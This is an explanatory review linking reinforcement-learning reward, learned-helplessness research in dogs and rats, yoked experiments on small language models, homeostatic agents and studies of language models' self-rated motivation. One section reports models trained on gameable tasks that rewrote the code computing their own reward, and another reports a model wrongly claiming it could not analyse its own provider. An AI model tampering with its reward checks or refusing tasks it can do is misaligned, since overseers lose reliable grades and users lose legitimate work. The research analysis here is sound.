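change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The baseline is roughly the agent's usual reward, so a better result than usual makes the action more likely and a worse one makes it less likely. The reward affects only the size and sign of the update.

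An agent chooses between left and right using a single weight z, called a logit. The probability of left is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 when z is 0. Suppose the agent goes left and receives a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The slope of the log-probability of left with respect to z is 1 minus the probability of left, or 0.5. So z rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of left rises to about 0.56. The same reward after a right turn would have lowered the probability of left to about 0.44.

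If a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does, the weight keeps changing but in no consistent direction. A rewarded left turn still raises z by 0.25, but a rewarded right turn lowers it by 0.25, and unrewarded turns have the opposite effects. These four results are equally likely, so on average they cancel. They also cancel if the agent already prefers left. If it turns left with probability 0.8, left turns are four times as common as right turns, but a rewarded left turn raises z by only 0.1, while a rewarded right turn lowers it by 0.4.

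In general, if p is the probability of left, the average change in z is

step size × p × (1 − p) × (average reward after left − average reward after right)

If a reward follows 90% of left turns and 10% of right turns, and the agent starts with a 0.5 probability of turning left, the average change is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The agent soon turns left nearly every time.

The difference in brackets is very close to what psychologists mean by control. According to Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, a subject controls an outcome if the outcome is more or less likely when the subject makes some response than when it doesn't. A rat that gets food 50% of the time when it presses a bar and 20% of the time when it doesn't has some control. If both figures are 50%, it has none, however much food it gets. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall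 that this idea broke with the behaviourism of 1967, which held that a reward strengthens whatever response it follows and ignored rewards that arrive without the response.

Policy-gradient training is sensitive to the same difference that Maier and Seligman thought animals could learn. No part of the program has to calculate this difference, because it emerges as updates accumulate over many actions. So agents and animals share a relation between causes and behaviour in how reward strengthens actions. This similarity does little to show whether the agent represents its own control, as Maier and Seligman believed animals did.

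### Does a trained model pursue reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward probably would not become the main goal of agents trained with it. Suppose that a robot's owner presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers a training update that strengthens whatever processing led to the rubbish going into the bin. The robot may later work out that the button triggers the updates, but this gives it no reason to seize the button, because its plans about the button have never been rewarded.

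The update rule supports part of this argument. Reward scales an update and need not appear in the agent's input, so training with rewards does not necessarily produce an agent that wants them. But the rule strengthens any processing that leads to a higher score, which can include processing about how the score works. A language model is more likely than the robot to come up with a plan aimed at the grader, because its training text describes graders, test files and reinforcement learning. If it tries such a plan and gets a high grade, training makes similar plans more probable.

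Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks where they could get the reward without doing the task. The models then rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, rarely, but often enough to measure.

This counts against any claim that trained models never act on the source of their reward, but the models may not have been pursuing reward. They may have only learned to edit whatever file checks their work. An experimenter could test this by telling the models that a different file now computes the reward. A model that pursues reward should switch to editing the new file, while a model that has only learned to tamper with checks should keep editing the old one. Turner's argument is still a good reason not to assume that every rewarded agent has reward as a goal, but it doesn't justify expecting a capable language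 model to lack that goal.

### Reward that the model reads

In ordinary use, when the weights stay fixed, a reward can affect a model only if it appears in the context. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 language models on rewards of this kind, using text versions of nine rodent experiments. The model sees a map drawn in keyboard characters and its rewards as numbers, then chooses to move forward, turn or stay. It can also write itself notes of up to 500 characters. Every task uses the same prompt, which doesn't explain what the task requires.

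In the operant chamber, which has two levers and a food tray, the model has to learn which lever gives a reward. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), succeeded on 100% of trials. The radial maze has eight arms, four of which end in a reward, and the model has to collect all four without re-entering an arm. The best open model managed this on 10% of trials, compared with a reference figure of 70% for rodents. The maze requires the model to keep track of where it has been for 20 steps or more, whereas in the chamber it can do well by repeating whatever was last rewarded.

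Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in the maze on every trial, so the failure there was not a general limit of language models. Stronger models did worse on the shuttle box, a task in which a signal warns of a coming penalty and the model has to cross to the other side in time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 95% of these trials, but most of the proprietary models succeeded on only 10% to 40%. Bugaud suggests that they were too cautious about acting early on. Six of the seven proprietary models had only ten trials per task in each of three map formats, and GPT-4.1 had only three. The published scores also come from each model's best format, so small differences between models mean little. The rodent figures are rough, because Bugaud estimated them from published learning curves for animals that had trained over several sessions.

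The word "reward" is harder to interpret in these tasks. The prompt tells the model that its only goal is to maximise total reward, and advises it to repeat what earns a positive number and change what earns a negative one. Food matters to a rat because of hunger and learning, and the score matters in policy-gradient training because it multiplies the update. In CheeseBench the number matters because of an instruction, and Bugaud lists the missing hunger drive among the simplifications. A model that presses the right lever has therefore shown that it can work out which action produces a number it was told to increase. This is useful evidence about in-context learning, but not about strengthening or attraction. One could check how much the instruction contributes by telling the model that the same number is a temperature reading and seeing whether it still presses the lever.

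### The dogs that did not escape

If reward strengthens actions only when it depends on them, what happens to a learner whose outcomes never depend on what it does? Psychologists came across this question by accident in the 1960s. According to Baratta and colleagues, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone with a shock to the feet. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to jump over a low barrier to end a shock, which other dogs learn very easily. When Overmier and Martin Seligman left out the tone, the dogs still failed. The two researchers wondered whether the dogs had learned to be helpless, since nothing the dogs did had affected the shocks.

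In 1967 Seligman and Steven Maier tested this idea with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these dogs had a yoked partner that received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but the partner's panel did nothing. The other eight dogs received no shocks. A day later, all 24 went into a box where jumping a barrier would end the shock. The dogs that had controlled their shocks and the dogs that had received none did well. Six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

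The yoked dogs were physically able to jump. Maier and Seligman mention that helpless dogs sometimes crossed the barrier between trials, and often bounded across at the end when someone opened the door on the far side. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third did not become helpless and escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs. Rats were harder to make helpless. They still learned to press a bar once to end a shock, and failed only when it took three presses.

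Maier and Seligman proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. On this theory, the dogs expected the same in the new box, so they stopped trying, and if a jump did end a shock they were slow to see the connection. The theory did not depend on shocks, so Maier and Seligman predicted that food an animal could not control would also interfere with later learning. But the theory did not easily explain why the passivity wore off after two or three days, since animals usually remember what they have learned for longer.

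### Which animal did the learning?

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their earlier theory and concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock. Such shock strongly activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, which produces the passivity and heightened fear. An animal that can end the shocks learns that it has control, and its prefrontal cortex then quiets those cells. The cells stay oversensitive for only a few days after uncontrollable shock, which explains why the passivity fades so soon.

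Observing behaviour alone could not settle which theory was right, because both predict that yoked animals will fail to escape and that animals with control will succeed. In the decisive experiment, José Amat and his colleagues used a drug to silence part of the prefrontal cortex while rats received tail shocks (*Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, 2005). Some rats could end the shocks by turning a wheel, and the others were their yoked partners. On the original theory, silencing the region should not matter, because a rat that can end its shocks learns nothing harmful and needs no protection. The revised theory predicts that silencing it should remove the protection that control provides.

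The silenced rats learned to turn the wheel as well as the others, but a day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, point out that silencing removed the benefit of having control but did not reduce the harm of lacking it. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008), in *Activation of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex During an Uncontrollable Stressor*, instead activated the region in rats that could not end their shocks, and these rats were protected as if they had been in control.

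Yoked rats may still learn that they lack control, but after these results such learning is no longer needed to explain their passivity. The results also show that an animal can control a shock without benefiting from that control. Female rats turn the wheel as well as males, yet Baratta and colleagues report that control doesn't protect them and doesn't engage the prefrontal pathway as it does in males. Despite the reversal of the original theory, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) still write in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control may lead to learned helplessness, although their title gives equal place to learned controllability.

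### Yoked copies of a language model

The two theories suggest different predictions for a machine. If a lack of control does the damage, a yoked machine should learn worse afterwards than one with no such history. If having control is what matters, the machine with control should learn better.

In an earlier yoked experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a passive agent on exactly the data that an active agent had generated, and the passive agent failed to learn the task that the active one had learned. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) examines whether control over rewards in one task changes how fast a model learns the next.

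Using two copies of a model, which begin with identical weights, also removes a weakness of the yoked design. In 1964 Russell Church pointed out that each shock ends when the animal with control acts, so the timing always suits that animal better than its partner. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias, because the animals in each pair are different individuals.

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trained only part of its last four layers. The model played a text game in which it answered A or B on each of two turns. Before the experiment, he trained it to answer B and then A. He then made pairs of copies and gave each copy 64 updates, with eight plays of the game per update.

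The copy with control had a 0.9 probability of receiving a reward of 1 after answering B then A, and a 0.1 probability after anything else. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for answering B on the first turn, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. The updates followed the policy-gradient rule, with the average result of the other seven plays as the baseline. Every update also included some training on a second game, the same for all copies.

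Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies' rewards did not depend on their answers, so those rewards did not consistently favour any answer. But the penalty did depend on their answers, and in 2,369 plays they avoided it by answering A twice. Schulz compares this to the yoked dogs, which pressed their panels less.

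He then cleared everything except the weights and taught each copy a new version of the game, with X and Y in place of A and B. Each copy learned all four possible answer sequences in separate runs. He measured its expected reward minus the cost at several times during 32 updates, and averaged the rise above its starting level. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins, where a point is a hundredth of a unit of reward. They gained more in all eight pairs. If control made no difference, all eight differences would have the same sign about once in 128 experiments.

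The copies with control learned faster, though both kinds of copy were close to the maximum after 16 updates. They weren't only relearning old answers, since the advantage also appeared on sequences that had never been the rewarded one. On the two sequences that repeat the same answer, the copies with control began 2.36 and 0.88 points of probability behind their twins. After four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead.

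To test whether having control had helped or lacking it had harmed, Schulz added reference copies that practised the second game without rewards. He used eight new starting models, each with its own 128 updates of preliminary training.

| Comparison of gains on the new game | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked, first eight pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 |
| Control minus yoked, four starting models of the larger Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 |
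| Control minus yoked, eight new starting models | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference, same eight | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference, same eight | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the copies that had no rewards, so nothing resembling helplessness appeared. The copies with control learned faster than both. This result is closer to the revised theory than to the original one, but under either theory it differs from the results in dogs. Yoked dogs did far worse than untreated dogs, and dogs with control did about as well as untreated dogs. Schulz concludes that the copies' faster learning is a second effect of control, separate from protection against stress, and that nobody yet knows whether it occurs in animals.

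### Control or practice?

The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins, and this practice might have made them faster. Schulz checked this by training another set of copies directly on the answers the copies with control had given, in the same order but without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so practice without reward reproduced about 88% of the benefit.

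In a second experiment, he gave both copies in each of 16 pairs the same practice by training them on the same answers, which he had written beforehand. Both received two rewards in every eight plays. For one copy the rewards always followed the answer B then A, and for the other they fell on two random plays. There was no cost this time. The new task was also less like the old one, with three options on each of three turns, and the copies learned it from correct answers instead of rewards. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers gained 8.67 points more than its twin in the probability of a fully correct response, and it gained more in all 16 pairs.

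This is good evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters even when the answers are the same. But "control" may overstate the result. The copies did not choose these answers, so control here means only that the rewards depended on the answers. Because of that dependence, all 64 updates pushed one copy towards the same sequence, while its twin's updates pushed in changing directions. Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers, or only training that keeps pushing the same way. The copies that practised without rewards make the second possibility look quite likely, since their training was almost perfectly consistent. A test could train copies on correct answers alone, with the same answer every time for half of them and a changing one for the rest. If the first half later learned faster, reward could not explain the difference.

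Schulz also looked for the source of the advantage inside the copies from the first experiment. He built a simplified model of each copy from its answers before the new task and its Jacobian, a table of how much each answer would shift if each weight changed slightly. Before training the copies on the new task, he used these models to predict the advantage on each of the four sequences. The predictions ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages from 3.27 to 5.39. When he gave both twins the same Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished. When he swapped their Jacobians, it reversed. Control had therefore changed how far a training step moved the copies' answers. How reward training produces this change is still unknown.

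All of this evidence comes from one author's experiments with button games on two small models. The second experiment compared only two kinds of copy, so we can't tell from it whether random rewards did harm. Schulz and Scheuber also consider the extrapolation explanation untested for this result, because Schulz ran no told copy. It would be surprising if a written description of rewards changed how fast a model's weights adapt, but the check would be easy to run. As a further check, they recommend running the same procedure on a network that has never trained on language and so has no characters to imitate.

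Schulz suggests that a grader with random errors might also slow a model's later learning, because the rewards depend less on the model's answers. Developers could test this in ordinary training by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of prompts. If he is right, the model should learn its next task more slowly as that share increases, even if its current answers look just as good.

### Helplessness by resemblance

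Other researchers have used the vocabulary of helplessness without manipulating control. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) analysed a single conversation of 86 turns. The model readily assessed outside companies and even fictional organisations, but said it could not do the task when asked about its own provider or the provider's policies. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, and suggests that training with human feedback may be a cause, but makes no firm causal claim and no claim about other models.

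A model that says it can't do something it evidently can do resembles a dog that doesn't jump, but their histories are nearly opposite. A helpless dog has received shocks that did not depend on its behaviour. If training taught the model to refuse, then refusing earned higher grades than answering, so the model had control by Maier and Seligman's definition and learned the behaviour that earned the higher grades. The consequences also differ, because helpless dogs failed even in a new apparatus that had little in common with the old one, whereas Lee's model refused on one subject and performed normally on the rest.

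Lee also gives an equation in which the strength of refusal depends on "alignment pressure" minus "competence". But Lee infers both quantities from the conversation and the model's responses, so the equation describes the refusals without explaining them. The equation would be testable if someone measured alignment pressure separately, for example by training copies of the model with different grades for the same answers.

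A history of bad outcomes isn't enough to establish learned helplessness either. Schulz and Scheuber found one study that applied the word "helplessness" to agents with such a history. Its agents stopped acting when they were trapped among punishments, but the study compared them with agents of other designs rather than with identical agents trained without the trap. A comparison with identical agents would still have shown only that the trap caused the inaction. Linking the inaction to a lack of control would also have required yoked partners that received the same punishments.

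## Motivation: needs, incentives and reported effort

Psychologists introduced motivation to explain why the same animal responds differently to the same stimulus at different times. A rat that has just eaten ignores a food pellet that it would have run for an hour ago, and tomorrow it will run for the same pellet again. The rat does not have to learn or unlearn anything for its behaviour to change.

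### Drive and incentive

In 1943, Clark Hull explained motivation in terms of drive, which links a need to behaviour that meets it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a need in Hull's theory as a deviation of the body from its set point, the level of something such as water or warmth at which the body works best. Eating removes a rat's need for food, and when the need returns overnight, so does the rat's interest in food pellets.

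Drive alone does not explain why rats hardly worked for nutrients delivered straight into the stomach, and Philip Teitelbaum's experiments raised a similar problem. *Contributions of Philip Teitelbaum to affective neuroscience* (Berridge, 2012) reports that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, refused all food and water and would have starved without tube feeding. After 10 or 20 days, bits of chocolate could tempt them to eat a little, long before they would eat enough ordinary chow to stay healthy. Although the rats badly needed food, whether they ate depended on what the food was.

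In incentive theories, motivation therefore depends on the thing on offer as well as the need. One principle, which Kent Berridge names after the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, is that the state of the body changes how attractive a particular cue is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* illustrates it with an experiment in which people saw happy, angry or neutral faces, flashed too briefly to notice, and then received a jug of fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and would pay more for the drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did less of each after angry faces. The faces made no difference to people who were not thirsty, so the effect is closer to multiplying thirst by the cue than to adding the two. The faces did not change people's reports of their own mood, so asking them how they felt would have missed the effect.

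### Telling motivation from reflex

A response can vary with an internal state without being motivated. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes older negative-feedback models, in which behaviour depends only on how far the internal state is from its set point. A thermostat works this way, and few people would call it motivated.

Under Teitelbaum's stricter test, an animal is motivated if it will learn an arbitrary response to obtain a goal. A hungry rat can learn to press a bar, pull a chain or turn in a circle for food, although none of these has anything to do with eating. In a reflex, by contrast, the link between stimulus and response is fixed, as when food in the mouth produces saliva. Alan Epstein, who studied the brain-damaged rats with Teitelbaum, later required that the subject pursue the goal flexibly, expect it before reaching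 it, and show affect, an emotional reaction to it.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Agent that learns by trial and error | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response varies with an internal state | Yes | Only if the designers include such a state | Varies with the context |
| Learns an arbitrary response for the goal | No | Yes | Yes, but usually for a goal that someone has stated |
| Expects the goal | No | Often computes a value for it | Can describe it in advance |
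| Shows affect | No | No accepted measure | Can produce words about feelings |

Suppose an electrician moves the heater to a second switch, which the thermostat could also operate. The thermostat would keep closing the old switch as the room got colder, so it fails Teitelbaum's test.

The trial-and-error agent passes the test almost automatically, because its training strengthens whatever action earns reward. Passing is therefore less informative about the agent than about a rat, which nobody designed to pass. The agent also does worse than the thermostat on the problem motivation was meant to solve. If its weights are fixed and it has no memory, the same observation always gives the same action probabilities, however much reward it has already collected.

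A language-model agent will type a nonsense word to open a file if a user asks for the file and the manual gives the word. But it would just as readily not type the word if the user wanted the file left closed, so the goal is the user's. To test whether the agent has a preference of its own, an experimenter could offer it two nonsense commands, one leading to programming tasks and the other to copying out numbers, without saying which is better. If the agent settled on the command that led to programming, and changed commands when the experimenter swapped them, this would be evidence that the tasks themselves have some attraction for it. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the agent was extrapolating from human writing, since people who write about programming often enjoy it.

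Expectation is easier to find in machines than affect. A temporal-difference agent computes the reward it expects, and an experimenter can check whether changing that estimate changes its behaviour. Affect has a behavioural measure in rats, which lick their lips at sugar water even when they will not work for it, but programs have no agreed equivalent. A program's statements about its feelings are a poor substitute. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out that a program may talk convincingly about enjoying sunsets, and that in the 1970s people confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their statements into questions.

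### Does motivation require a body?

One might object that all three systems fail for a simpler reason: they do not need anything. Hunger sends an animal to find food because the animal will die without it. If a number in a computer's memory falls, nothing happens to the computer unless a programmer has arranged it. On this argument, a program could behave exactly like a hungry animal without being hungry, because nothing is at stake for it.

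Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. They would reply that hunger is the state that rises with deprivation, makes food attractive and prompts whatever behaviour has obtained food before. Metabolism explains why animals have such a state, but it isn't part of the state itself. Animal experiments give this reply some support. Teitelbaum's rats desperately needed food but had no motivation to eat it, while other rats worked for saccharin, which contains no nourishment. Need and motivation can therefore each occur without the other. A defender of the bodily argument could still make the weaker claim that only a creature with some needs can have any motives at all, which these experiments don't test.

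Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes a good test case, because its agents have something to regulate but no metabolism. Yoshida and colleagues define the agent's drive as its distance from its set points:

drive = (sum of |set point − current level|ᵐ)^(1/n)

The sum covers every regulated variable, such as food and water, and m and n are numbers that the researcher chooses. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes. If m is 4 and n is 2, an agent that regulates only food has a drive equal to its shortage squared. Two units of food then have these values:

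| State of the agent | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for two units of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six units short of food | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Two units short of food | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Full | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Six units short of both food and water | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |

The same food is worth five times as much to the hungrier agent and punishes a full one. Thirst lowers the value of food, an effect Yoshida and colleagues report in animals too. The agent also avoids risk. When it is six units short, two certain units are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 16 on average, because the last units before the set point reduce drive the least.

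The equation allows hunger to raise the value of food, but whether it does depends on the values the researcher chooses for m and n. If both are 2, the drive of an agent that regulates only food equals its shortage, so two units of food are worth 2 whether the agent is six units short or two.

The agent learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over time, with later ones discounted. Without discounting, it would gain nothing by reducing its drive sooner. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so the rewards from a drive of 36 to a drive of 0 add up to 36 by any route. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, going from 36 to 16 to 0 is worth 20 + 0.9 × 16 = 34.4, while waiting one step and then going straight to 0 is worth 0.9 × 36 = 32.4. Maximising discounted reward therefore keeps the agent's deviations small in the long run.

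This can produce behaviour that a thermostat would not show. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold. At first its temperature drops every time, but later it starts to shiver at the bell, which briefly takes it above its set point and then offsets the cold. This response was not programmed and depends on a learned prediction, so it goes some way towards meeting Epstein's requirement of expectation. In other simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food.

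The experiments with stomach infusions and saccharin are harder for the theory to explain. Yoshida and colleagues mention an extension in which taste predicts what a food will do for the body. Saccharin would then work by producing a false prediction.

The Bindra-Toates principle suggests a harder test, in which an agent learns that a lever gives salt while it has plenty of salt, and then runs short for the first time. If the shortage directly changes the value of salt, the lever should become attractive at once, before the agent has earned any salt in its new state. An agent that has only learned the value of actions in states it has already experienced would have no basis for valuing the lever more, but one that could work out how salt affects its internal state might do so.

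The strongest point for the bodily argument is that a researcher can change the agent's set point for food from 10 to 3, and the agent will then keep its level at 3. An animal's set points can't be changed so freely. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) treats regulated variables as fundamental to an agent's ability to function, and describes vulnerability as a loop in which a poor internal state becomes harder to correct. For example, a starving animal is weak, so it has more trouble finding food.

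But a programmer can also build this loop by making a simulated agent slow down as its energy falls, so that a badly placed set point would have consequences for the agent. A program can therefore satisfy the bodily argument if the argument requires only that loop. If the argument also requires living tissue, no behaviour could count as evidence for or against it, so it is not about a construct that explains behaviour. It might still bear on whether the agent feels anything.

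Homeostatic agents share several relations between deprivation and behaviour with hungry animals, which supports the second of the three claims that people can make by using a word like "hunger". These agents have several causes and several effects, whereas Grey Walter's tortoise had only one of each. Some of the agents' behaviour also follows from the equation without being written into it. Animals may compute reward differently, although Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that hunger and thirst alter dopamine signals as the theory would predict.

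### Intrinsic motivation and the fruit fly

Animals explore even when they are fed, warm and safe. Engineers imitate this with intrinsic-motivation algorithms, which calculate reward from the agent's own experience instead of from success at a task. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these algorithms into three families.

Curiosity algorithms typically reward an agent for encountering things it cannot yet predict. As the agent's predictions improve, the reward fades and the agent moves on. This looks a little like getting full, except that interest in a familiar thing does not return unless the agent forgets it. Entropy algorithms reward variety, whether or not the agent could have predicted it. Kutscher and colleagues mention mice that prefer highly variable sights and sounds even after these have become familiar. Competency algorithms reward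 an agent for influencing what it senses.

To find out which of these best resembles an animal, Kutscher and colleagues trained agents with 20 algorithms in the simulated body of a fruit fly. Ten times a second, each agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. It made 50 million choices, and its only reward was the intrinsic one. The researchers then froze its weights and placed it on a virtual ball in the dark for nine runs of 30 minutes.

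The comparison came from an earlier experiment by Brezovec and colleagues, in which nine real flies walked on a ball in darkness with their heads held still. Activity in one part of a fly's brain weakly predicted, 8 to 15 seconds in advance, whether its next turn would be left or right. A statistical model that used this activity was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a similar model that used only the fly's recent movements and 50% for guessing.

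The best match was a competency algorithm called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need". The program gives the agent a label, called a skill, and a second network tries to guess the label from what the agent senses. At each step

reward = log(probability the guesser gives to the right label) − log(probability of the action the agent took)

The DIAYN agent gets more reward when its behaviour makes its label easy to guess, and also when it takes actions it seldom takes. The statistical model predicted turns with 82.1% accuracy from DIAYN's internal activity and 74.7% from its movements. Both figures are well above the fly's, but the ratio of the first to the second is 1.10 for both DIAYN and the fly. DIAYN's nine runs varied in their preference for left or right about as widely as the nine flies did. Nine of the 20 algorithms produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction.

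Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that evolution favours a population whose members explore differently. Their experiment is better evidence about individual style than about motivation. Each DIAYN run kept the same label for the full half hour, and the network received that label as input, so it isn't surprising that the network's activity predicted turns. The label alone cannot explain how varied the DIAYN runs were, because an untrained network and another algorithm with the same schedule of labels both gave much less varied runs. However, with only 20 policies for 20 algorithms, it is hard to tell a good algorithm from a lucky training run.

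The intrinsic reward had also shaped the agents' weights before the test began, and it had no further effect while they were on the ball. Nobody changed the agents' or the flies' state beforehand, for example by keeping some in dull surroundings to see if they explored more afterwards. Without such a manipulation, the results show that flies and agents move in similar ways and have some similar internal activity, but not that they share a motive.

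### Asking language models how motivated they are

Language models in ordinary use have neither a set point nor an intrinsic reward, but they can answer questions about motivation. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put such questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They wrote 1,305 short tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate its motivation for each task from 0 to 100. (The prompt itself put the bottom of the scale at 1.)

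When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at about 0.88 on average. Models rated programming tasks high and repetitive tasks low, and task category accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Their explanations used words such as "fun" for highly rated tasks and "tedious" for low-rated ones.

The motivation ratings also partly predicted how the models' answers were graded. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including effort, and the average grade had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 with the ratings. The lower figure comes from ratings made before the task and is the better guide, because a model that rated its motivation afterwards had its own answer in the context. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in grades.

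In another experiment, researchers showed the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one from each pair and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher in a separate session, by 12 points on average. They never did the tasks, because the researchers stopped the output as soon as the model named one.

Nahum and colleagues then added one of ten sentences before each task to raise or lower motivation. One promised $1,000 for success, and another described the task as futile. The averages over all five models for six of these sentences were as follows.

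| Added sentence | Motivation rating before the task | Judged effort | Judged performance | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.56 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.58 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Money for success | 82.4 | 5.42 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 5.43 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Threat of punishment | 87.4 | 4.96 | 4.87 | 411 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.38 | 5.16 | 465 |
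| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 381 |

The discouraging sentences lowered ratings, effort and performance. Those meant to motivate raised ratings but had mixed effects on effort and performance. Encouragement, for instance, raised judged effort in GPT-4o and lowered it in Llama. All ten sentences, including the eight meant to motivate, lowered average performance. Some models did improve with some sentences, and Nahum and colleagues warn that averages hide such differences. In the choice experiment, models picked a task with money attached 81% of the time and a task described as futile 12.5% of the time.

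Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, and that motivation is a coherent construct that organises the models' behaviour. They make no claim about an internal state, but their results do not fully support the second conclusion.

One problem is that the futility sentence ends with "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that then tries less hard may be following an instruction. The comparison condition had no added sentence, so we also can't tell how much of the fall in performance any irrelevant sentence before the task would have caused. Two control sentences would help, one about the weather and one that calls the task important but asks for little effort. If effort fell as much with the second, the instruction would be enough to explain the result.

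The models have also read a great deal about what people find tedious or fun. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about people and 0.39 with the answers about AI systems. The models gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which people thought would motivate a person but not an AI system. Language models can't physically care for animals, so this rating looks more like a continuation of human writing than a report about the model. Because the whole experiment is text, a forecast test would be easy to run on the ratings, the choices and the effects of the added sentences.

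The measure of effort is weak as well. An experimenter can count a rat's bar presses, but here GPT-4o rated effort by how detailed and thorough an answer looked, and its effort ratings correlated at 0.81 with its quality ratings. Some of the answers it rated were its own. Length is more objective, but a short answer may just be concise, and the researchers cut answers off at 1,000 tokens.

Some of the correlation between ratings and grades may come from what the models were able or allowed to do. The tasks included 169 that required physical action and 70 that a model should refuse. A model may rate such a task low and then fail to complete it, which would produce a correlation even if motivation had no effect on its work. Calculating the correlation within each category would show how much of it remains.

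All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, and the amount of work they do before giving up would measure effort better than a judge's impression does. It is unknown whether their ratings would predict this amount.

Nahum and colleagues found that a model rates the same task much the same way each time, when each rating is made in a new session with no earlier context. This high reliability shows that the ratings depend on the task, but it is less helpful than it seems because motivation was supposed to explain changes over time. A measure of hunger, for example, should give different results before and after dinner.

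### Is motivation a black box?

The threat of punishment gives the strongest reason to doubt that a single state underlies both ratings and effort. It raised the models' ratings by 12 points, but judged effort fell more than it did with either discouraging sentence, and answers became 24% shorter. If one state controlled both, they should have moved together. As with the imagined drug that makes rats eat more but not work for food, "motivation" may cover more than one thing.

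Some psychologists think this is true of people too. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) object to using terms such as the "need for competence" to explain why people explore, practise and solve puzzles. Saying that people explore because they need to master their surroundings leaves out what that need is and how it produces exploring. Because the need seems to explain so much, researchers stop looking for the mechanism behind it. Murayama and Jach do not call such terms circular, since they accept that the terms can predict new behaviour. They add that nobody can measure a construct's effect without knowing what the construct includes. For example, researchers studying how the need for competence affects exam results must decide whether self-esteem is a separate cause or part of the need, and the construct gives them no way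 to tell.

This charge applies less to hunger, because Hull tied it to a shortage in the body. Murayama and Jach propose that the behaviour attributed to higher motives is really caused by mental computations, such as one that treats information as rewarding. People notice the regularities these computations produce and call them motivation.

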